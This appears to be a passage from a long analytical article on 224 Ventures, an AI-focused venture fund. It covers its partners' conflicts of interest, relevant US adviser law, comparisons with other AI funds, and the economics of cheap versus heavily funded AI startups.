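LeCun would have much more money at stake in AMI than in the robot startup. Suppose 224 buys 5% of the startup for $2.5 million, later funding rounds dilute its stake to 2.5%, and someone then buys the startup for $1 billion. 224 would receive $25 million, a profit of $22.5 million. Carried interest at 20% would be $4.5 million, and LeCun's third would be $1.5 million.

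His stake in AMI is undisclosed, but if it were 10%, it would be worth about $453 million at the March price. A 0.33% fall in AMI's value would then cost him as much as the startup's success earned him. Even if he owned only 1%, a 3.3% fall would cancel out that gain, and a successful competitor could easily cause a fall that large.

He might still vote for the startup if he thought that competition helps the field, or that the startup would make a good partner for AMI. He might even be too generous because its founders share his view of how AI should work. The founders and the limited partners couldn't tell which motive decided his vote.

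The standard remedy is recusal, in which the conflicted partner takes no part in the discussion or the vote. If LeCun recused himself, Vinyals and Johnson could still decide, but 224 would lose its best judge of world models on a deal where it needed one. Johnson could pay an outside expert to assess the technology, but that would take time and reveal the startup's plans to another person.

A startup competing with Discovery Loop would be harder to handle. Vinyals co-founded Discovery Loop and LeCun has invested in it, so both have a financial interest. If both stepped aside, Johnson would decide alone, without either of the scientists 224 advertises, and the fund couldn't invest if its rules require two votes. The firm could let LeCun vote if his stake is small, but it would first need to know the size of the stake.

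Founders should ask which partners will vote on their company and whether any of them owns shares in a competitor. Limited partners need to know who decides what counts as a competitor, since recusal is of little use if partners decide this for themselves. They could also ask how often partners have recused themselves. It would be surprising if none had, given that the firm invests in robotics and AI infrastructure.

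The same problem would arise if AMI or Discovery Loop wanted to buy a startup in 224's portfolio. Both have raised more than $1 billion, so they could afford it. A low price would help the partner's company and hurt the fund. Funds usually deal with this by getting an independent valuation and asking the limited partners' advisory committee to approve the sale. However, valuations of young startups vary so widely that an appraiser can defend a low price almost as easily as a high one.

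### Who might hire the staff

AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, was previously chief executive of Nabla, a medical AI startup in which LeCun had invested. According to aggregoctt's *Yann LeCun confirms his new ‘world model’ startup, reportedly seeks $5B+ valuation*, a repost of a news story, Nabla also signed a partnership to use AMI's models.

There is no sign that the move harmed Nabla. It had raised $120 million by then, and two of its investors, Cathay Innovation and HV Capital, also backed AMI. But a startup with six employees would struggle to replace its chief executive or its best engineer.

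Discovery Loop is also competing for talent. Dean writes that it received thousands of applications within a day of launching and held more than 400 in-person interviews before it had an office. Many of its 43 staff have founded companies or led important projects, so it clearly hires the kind of people 224 wants to back. An engineer at a struggling startup might be very tempted by a job there.

A founder can ask the partners to promise in writing that their companies won't recruit the startup's staff for a year or two, but this protection is weak. 224 can't bind AMI or Discovery Loop, so those companies would have to sign too, and the promise usually wouldn't stop an employee from applying on their own. A lawyer should draft the promise, because California bans most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, and competition law limits employers' agreements not to hire each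 other's staff. The founder could also ask Johnson whether anyone has moved from a company 224 considered to one of the partners' companies.

### Limited partners who work for rivals

Everything Startups describes 224's limited partners as a source of deals for the fund, and of customers, employees and later investors for its startups. These connections could help a founder a lot, but some of the limited partners work for large AI labs that could copy the startup's product.

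Limited partners don't usually see startups' pitches. They get periodic reports that list the fund's investments and their values, with little technical detail. The risk is greater at 224 because the network is part of what the firm offers. If Johnson asks a limited partner at a large lab whether a startup's idea is any good, that person, who may own shares in the lab, learns about the idea.

Confidential information could also pass from the lab to 224. Suppose the limited partner replies that the startup is doomed because the lab will release the same product in March. That would help 224 avoid a bad investment, but the limited partner would probably be breaking a promise to their employer. The lab could sue them, and possibly 224 if it used the information.

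Fund agreements normally require limited partners to keep information confidential and let the general partner withhold it from anyone with a conflict. These clauses are hard to enforce when people discuss work informally. A founder can ask 224 to disclose the employers of any limited partners who will hear about the company, and can ask for the right to refuse before 224 consults them. Lab employees who want to invest should first check their employer's rules on outside investments.

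A limited partner who might become a customer has another conflict. Suppose the head of AI at a large company has put $41,000 into 224's $81 million fund and is choosing between two suppliers, one of them backed by 224. If that startup alone eventually returned the whole fund, their share before carried interest would be about $41,000. The executive should tell their employer about the investment and let a colleague choose, even though this is a small sum for a senior executive and a single contract would rarely determine whether a startup succeeds. Founders should also be wary of treating such a sale as proof of demand, because the next investor may ask who the customers are.

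### Time

LeCun has at least five roles. He works for AMI, 224 and Hiro, is still a professor at New York University and, according to the AI Alliance, is its chief science adviser. Vinyals has fewer titles but is helping to build a company that is only four months old.

If 224 backs 17 companies over three years and the partners seriously study ten for each one they choose, they will study 170. At five hours per company, that would be 850 hours for each partner, or between five and six hours a week. A busy person could manage this, but this rough estimate leaves out the time spent finding startups and helping them afterwards.

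Fund agreements often require the main partners to spend most of their working time on the fund. LeCun and Vinyals almost certainly couldn't accept that. 224 could set a lower minimum number of hours, but limited partners would have no practical way to check whether the two had worked them, and attendance at meetings wouldn't show whether a partner had done the reading.

A "key person" clause is easier to enforce. It stops a fund from making new investments if a named partner leaves or stops working on it, unless the limited partners agree to continue. If the clause names only Johnson, someone who invested because of LeCun would have no protection if LeCun left. If it names all three, a crisis at AMI or Discovery Loop could stop 224 from making new investments. A limited partner therefore has reason to check who is named before signing. A founder can test the scientists' availability by requesting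 a one-hour technical meeting with one of them before accepting the money.

### What US law requires

US law allows most of these conflicts if the adviser discloses them and the client agrees. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers the firm that manages a venture fund, and its ban on fraud applies even to advisers that don't have to register with the SEC. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that the act reflects a fiduciary duty, which requires an adviser to put the client's interests ahead of its own. Under 2019 SEC guidance, an adviser must eliminate a conflict or explain it well enough for the client to give informed consent.

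A federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that the client is the fund, not each limited partner. A fund can't consent by itself, so its advisory committee usually consents for it. A person who has committed $41,000 will probably depend on the University of Illinois, or whoever else sits on that committee, to ask difficult questions.

A separate SEC rule protects limited partners more directly by forbidding advisers to mislead a fund's investors, even through carelessness. 224 could break this rule if it told investors that its partners invest only through the firm and left out important exceptions. An adviser also needs a client's consent before selling the client securities from the adviser's own account. A careful firm would apply the same rule if LeCun wanted to sell his personal shares to the fund.

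Registered advisers must also appoint a chief compliance officer, give clients a written description of their conflicts, and adopt a code of ethics. Under that code, people with access to a fund's investment plans need approval before buying privately sold shares. If 224 were registered and LeCun had such access, he would have needed approval to invest in Discovery Loop. Exempt advisers don't have to follow that rule, but they need written policies to prevent the misuse of confidential information that could affect securities prices. The SEC's public database of advisers shows whether a firm is registered or exempt.

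The SEC tried to add stricter rules for private funds in 2023, including limits on giving some investors better terms than others. A federal appeals court struck them down in June 2024, so limited partners have to negotiate these protections themselves. They also need to read the fund agreement closely, because Delaware, where most US venture funds are organised, lets a partnership remove nearly all state-law fiduciary duties. The federal duty remains, but limited partners can rarely sue for damages under the 1940 act and mostly rely on the SEC to enforce the duty.

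None of this helps founders much. 224 owes its duty to its fund, so it may have to use what it learns from one startup's pitch when deciding whether to back another. Trade secret law can help a founder whose ideas someone steals, but only if the founder took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Sending them to a venture firm without a confidentiality agreement could weaken the founder's claim.

### Why the overlaps are also useful

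If LeCun and Vinyals gave up everything that creates a conflict, they would be much less valuable to 224. Alvarez says "amazing AI entrepreneurs" want to work with Hiro because of LeCun, and Hiro heard about AMI early because LeCun was already talking to the firm. 224 hopes to benefit from similar connections.

Discovery Loop could be an especially good source of startups. It will interview some people it doesn't hire and others who decide to start a company instead. After learning how they think about a hard problem, Vinyals could introduce them to Johnson. He should ask their permission first, since they applied for a job and may not want an investor to know that they are leaving their current one.

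The partners' companies could also become customers or suppliers of the startups 224 backs. Nabla's agreement with AMI gives Nabla access to technology that few other companies have. Such relationships create another conflict, because LeCun would benefit if 224 funded startups that spent the money on AMI's models. But a startup that needs a world model might have bought one from AMI anyway, and it would have easy access to the people who built the model.

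For most founders, these advantages probably outweigh the risks. A company that uses AI to process insurance claims has little to fear from AMI or Discovery Loop and could gain a lot from an hour with someone who helped build Gemini. A startup whose main asset is an unpublished method for training robots should be much more careful, and may be better off taking money from a fund whose partners have no AI companies of their own.

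## How 224 Ventures compares with other funds for AI startups

A founder who wants technical investors has many alternatives to 224. Some funds have AI researchers or engineers as partners, and others have raised money from people at the large AI labs. For a founder, the biggest differences are whether the fund will lead a round and how much time its experts have.

AIX Ventures, Johnson's former firm, is the closest match. Its *FAQs* gives the same check size as 224, $1 million to $5 million, but AIX also leads rounds and invests as late as Series A. Its experts still have other jobs, according to AIX's *About AIX*. The FAQs name Johnson as head of the full-time team a year after he left, so the terms may also be out of date and are worth confirming. AIX's $202 million fund is almost three years old and may have little left for new companies. The directory entry *AIX Ventures* lists a third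 fund from June 2026 but not its size.

Zero Shot, where three of the five partners come from OpenAI, is more like 224 in how it invests. According to F4 Fund's *Zero Shot Fund Research*, it had raised $20 million of a $100 million target by April 2026, writes checks of $500,000 to $3 million, and invests in rounds led by others. Venture Capital Archive, another directory, puts the checks at $250,000 to $1.5 million.

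Pebblebed leads rounds and makes about 20 investments per fund. Its site doesn't list a fund size, but under the fee and reserve assumptions used earlier for 224, 20 checks averaging $3.5 million would need a fund of about $130 million. Air Street Capital also leads rounds. Its founder and only general partner, Nathan Benaich, says in *Air Street Capital announces $232M Fund III to back AI-first companies* that it can invest up to $15 million in an early round. Merantix Capital has closed a €103 million fund for European AI startups (Stanciuc, 2026, *Merantix Capital closes a €103m fund to back early-stage European AI*).

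| Fund | Target | Raised | Check | Leads? | Technical partners full time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 Ventures | $81 million | About $30 million at launch | $1 million to $5 million | No | No |
| AIX Ventures II | — | $202 million | $1 million to $5 million | Yes | No |
| Zero Shot | $100 million | $20 million by April 2026 | Directories disagree | No | Unclear |
| Pebblebed | — | — | $2 million to $5 million | Yes | Probably |
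| Air Street III | — | $232 million | $500,000 to $15 million | Yes | Probably, with one partner |
| Merantix Capital | — | €103 million | — | — | Unclear |

A dash marks a figure without a reliable source. The Zero Shot row is the least reliable because its figures come from directories. The AIX, Pebblebed and Air Street figures come from the firms themselves, which know their own terms but have an interest in looking generous.

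Some funds have AI experts only as limited partners. Axiom Partners (2026) announced a $52 million first fund with money from eight institutions and from executives at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Stephanie Zhan's new fund reportedly has Jeff Dean as a limited partner. Those names alone aren't a good reason for a founder to choose either fund, since its limited partners may never meet the startups.

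### What each kind of investor offers and costs

A lead investor makes the rest of the round much easier to fill and has the strongest reason to help the startup afterwards. But the founder can't easily get rid of that investor if the relationship goes badly.

The leads in the table also decide differently. At Air Street, Benaich decides alone, so a founder can get a quick answer, but no other partner can take over if he loses interest. AIX holds an introductory call, then a meeting with one or more investment partners, then a committee vote on a written memo. A founder therefore meets at least one practising expert before the vote, and could reasonably ask 224 for the same. AIX also looks for early revenue, so it may be less suitable for a researcher with a promising model but no customers.

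Large venture firms can lead a seed round and then keep investing for years. But if one of them declines to invest in the Series A, other investors will wonder what it knows. 224 carries less of this risk because nobody expects it to lead the next round.

A venture studio helps start companies. Merantix divides its fund evenly between companies from its own studio and direct investments in other startups, with about €51.5 million for each. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, runs a larger studio with more than $370 million. According to *AI Fund*, a page on Ng's website, the studio builds teams, tests markets and acts as a "minor co-founder".

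A studio can be very useful to someone who understands hospitals or shipping but has no engineers. In return, it can take a large share of the company. If a studio took 20% for its early work and seed investors then bought 20%, the founders would have 64% instead of 80%. A team that can already build its product probably shouldn't give up that much equity for a studio's help.

224 and Zero Shot offer expert contacts without asking for control, but neither can start a priced round. Founders may also prefer the way LeCun used to invest. As an angel investor, he could join a round with $25,000, which buys 0.06% of a company worth $40 million. Now that he invests through 224, his involvement normally comes with a check of at least $1 million, which buys 2.5% of the same company.

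The limited partners differ too. AIX's first fund had money from Bain Capital Ventures, Foundation Capital, Khosla Ventures and Lux Capital, according to AIX Ventures (2024). Those firms can lead a startup's next round, while the people who invested in 224 are better placed to become customers or employees.

### Filling an $8 million round

Suppose a team building billing software for hospitals wants to raise $8 million and has offers from two lead investors. A large venture firm would invest all $8 million at a post-money valuation of $44 million. A specialist AI fund would invest $4.8 million at a post-money valuation of $40 million, and the team would have to find the other $3.2 million.

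The existing owners would keep 81.8% of the company with the large firm and 80% with the specialist. The specialist's offer is better for them if its help, and that of the smaller investors, makes the company at least 2.3% more valuable, which is a modest requirement. But the large firm's offer is simpler, and a team running out of cash might sensibly take it.

This team has a year of cash left and chooses the specialist fund. The remaining $3.2 million will buy 8% of the company whoever invests it, so the founders only have to decide how much of it to take from 224.

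| 224 invests | 224 owns | Left for other investors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | $3.2 million |
| $1 million | 2.5% | $2.2 million |
| $2.5 million | 6.25% | $700,000 |
| $3.2 million | 8% | Nothing |

The best choice is probably to take $1 million from 224. The founders would get the same three partners as with a larger check, and could offer the other $2.2 million to people who know how hospitals buy software. For example, another small fund could invest $1 million and 24 hospital executives could invest $50,000 each. Those executives may help sales more than a second $1 million from 224 would.

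Taking $2.5 million makes more sense if the founders can't find enough other investors or their biggest problem is hiring AI researchers. A team training models for robots competes with LeCun's AMI Labs, so it might take no money from 224 Ventures.

A larger check would also make the company depend more on 224 later. Suppose it needs another $1.5 million before its Series A and asks each investor for a proportional share. 224's share would be about $188,000 if it had invested $1 million, or $469,000 if it had invested $2.5 million. A $30 million fund that reserves a third of its investable money has $8 million for such requests from all its companies, so the founders should ask Johnson how much he sets aside for each one.

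The team could ask Johnson early on for introductions to possible lead investors. These require no money from 224 and would quickly show whether the fund's network is useful. But the team shouldn't count on 224's money until a lead investor has signed.

### The fund's size against the market

US startups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 44% more than in all of 2021, the previous record year. AI companies took 82.7% of that, or about $427 billion, according to the National Venture Capital Association and PitchBook. The OECD's reported share for 2025 is 61%, but that covers the whole world, so the difference doesn't measure one year's growth.

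These shares are a poor guide to how easily a new AI startup can raise money, because a few giant rounds dominate them. US startups raised about $417 billion in the first half of the year and $98.4 billion in the third quarter, less than half the average of the first two quarters. Startups worldwide raised $170.9 billion in the third quarter, and Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) also describes investors putting billions into a small number of AI rounds.

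In the first half, 87.5% of US venture money went to rounds of $100 million or more. 224 is better compared with the rest, about $52 billion across all industries and stages. If that pace held and 224 invested $81 million over three years, it would supply roughly one dollar in every 4,000. That is far too little to affect prices, but 224 needs only about 17 companies to invest in.

224 Ventures may find it harder to raise the $81 million than to invest it. US venture funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and first-time funds got about 4.5% of that. 81 first-time funds closed, which puts the year on course for the lowest count in a decade. Funds of at least $500 million were 6% of the funds that closed but raised 78.1% of the money.

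The successful first-time funds raised about $60 million on average. 224's $81 million target is about a third above that, and the $30 million it had at launch was half the average. A few big funds probably raise the average, so the typical new fund is likely smaller. At the low end, two Google alumni closed an $11.3 million fund for early-stage AI startups (Sunil, 2026, *Google alumni close $11.3 million fund to back early-stage AI startups*). Axiom's $52 million shows that a new manager with strong AI connections can raise much more. 224's target looks ambitious but possible.

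The median North American venture fund started in the past decade has paid its limited partners less than they put in, according to GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026). This has made investors reluctant. Institutions still waiting for their money have less to commit and tend to give it to firms they already know. Five firms received 73.1% of the money committed in the first quarter.

224 may partly avoid this problem because so many of its backers are individuals who work in AI, some of whom have probably made a lot of money from their employers' shares. But if the price of AI companies fell sharply, many of these backers could lose wealth, and perhaps their jobs, at the same time, and some might struggle to pay their remaining instalments. A founder relying on 224 for later money, or a limited partner considering the fund, can ask what happens when a backer misses an instalment.

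Location doesn't seem to help either. Robbins (2026) reports in *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* that New York has overtaken the Bay Area in fund closings by emerging managers for the first time in 20 years. 224 is raising money in the Bay Area, though many of the people it hopes to back live there.

### Cheap models and billion-dollar seed rounds

224 hopes to find researchers who can build good models without much money. Many prominent researchers are raising far more, including 224's own partners, whose startups AMI Labs and Discovery Loop each raised more than $1 billion in a first round. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025, and Periodic Labs, which uses AI to search for new materials, raised $300 million. *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Kevin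 Weil, formerly OpenAI's product chief, wanted a valuation of at least $750 million for a new AI science company, which is more than seven times 224's limit.

The case for raising this much is that general-purpose research needs expensive computing and people. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion comes to about $28 million for each of its 43 staff, and *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* says the money will go towards hiring and computing. The best example is Anthropic, which a fund with 224's rules would have missed. It began with a $124 million round in 2021, an extraordinary amount for a new company at the time, and now builds some of the most capable models in the world.

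A large round doesn't guarantee success, though. Adept, which was building AI agents, had raised more than $400 million when Amazon hired its founders and licensed its technology in 2024. The newest heavily funded startups are too young to judge.

The best examples of cheap models are more specialised. Profluent, which designs proteins with AI, started with a $9 million seed round and had raised about $44 million by the time it released an AI-designed gene editor in 2024. Benaich, an investor in Profluent, calls the editor the first AI-designed CRISPR system. Midjourney built a leading image generator without venture capital, so its success benefits its owners but not venture funds.

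Black Forest Labs, another image company, released its first model in 2024 after a $31 million seed round, then raised $300 million the next year at a valuation of $3.25 billion. A company that starts efficiently can still spend heavily later. These examples are also famous successes, and many model companies that spent little have surely failed unnoticed.

DeepSeek's V3, the usual example of a cheap general-purpose model, is a poor guide to what a startup would have to spend. The Chinese lab reported in December 2024 that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, which it priced at $2 an hour, or $5.6 million. That figure excluded salaries and earlier experiments, and DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, already owned thousands of chips. At the same price, a $2.5 million check from 224 would pay for less than half of the final run.

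224's idea is much more plausible for specialised models than for general ones. A small team can adapt a model that someone else has released, or train its own on a narrow problem such as protein design, and spend most of its money on data and testing.

A competitor can train a cheap model too, so the startup needs something else that is hard to copy, such as unpublished experimental results or customers who would find it painful to switch. Pebblebed looks for "self-protecting ideas", which are easy to describe but very hard to carry out. A founder pitching 224 should expect to be asked what makes the startup hard to copy, and low training costs don't answer that. Large labs can use the same efficient methods and may release a general model that does the specialised job well enough.

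The strongest argument for investing in cheap companies is that they don't have to become as valuable to give the same return. AMI was worth $4.53 billion after its first round, so it would have to reach about $227 billion for those investors to make 50 times their money, even with no dilution. A startup that began at $50 million would need to reach only $2.5 billion. Companies that raise money at high prices can also lose value for years. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021, during the previous boom, sell at a 59.1% discount, according to *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026).

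A company that needs less money also dilutes its early investors less, though this helps a fund much less than picking the right company does. Suppose 224 buys 5% of a startup that stops raising money after its Series B. With the same median rounds and employee shares as before, 224 would keep about 3% instead of 2.5%, and the startup would have to sell for $2.7 billion instead of $3.2 billion to return the $81 million fund.
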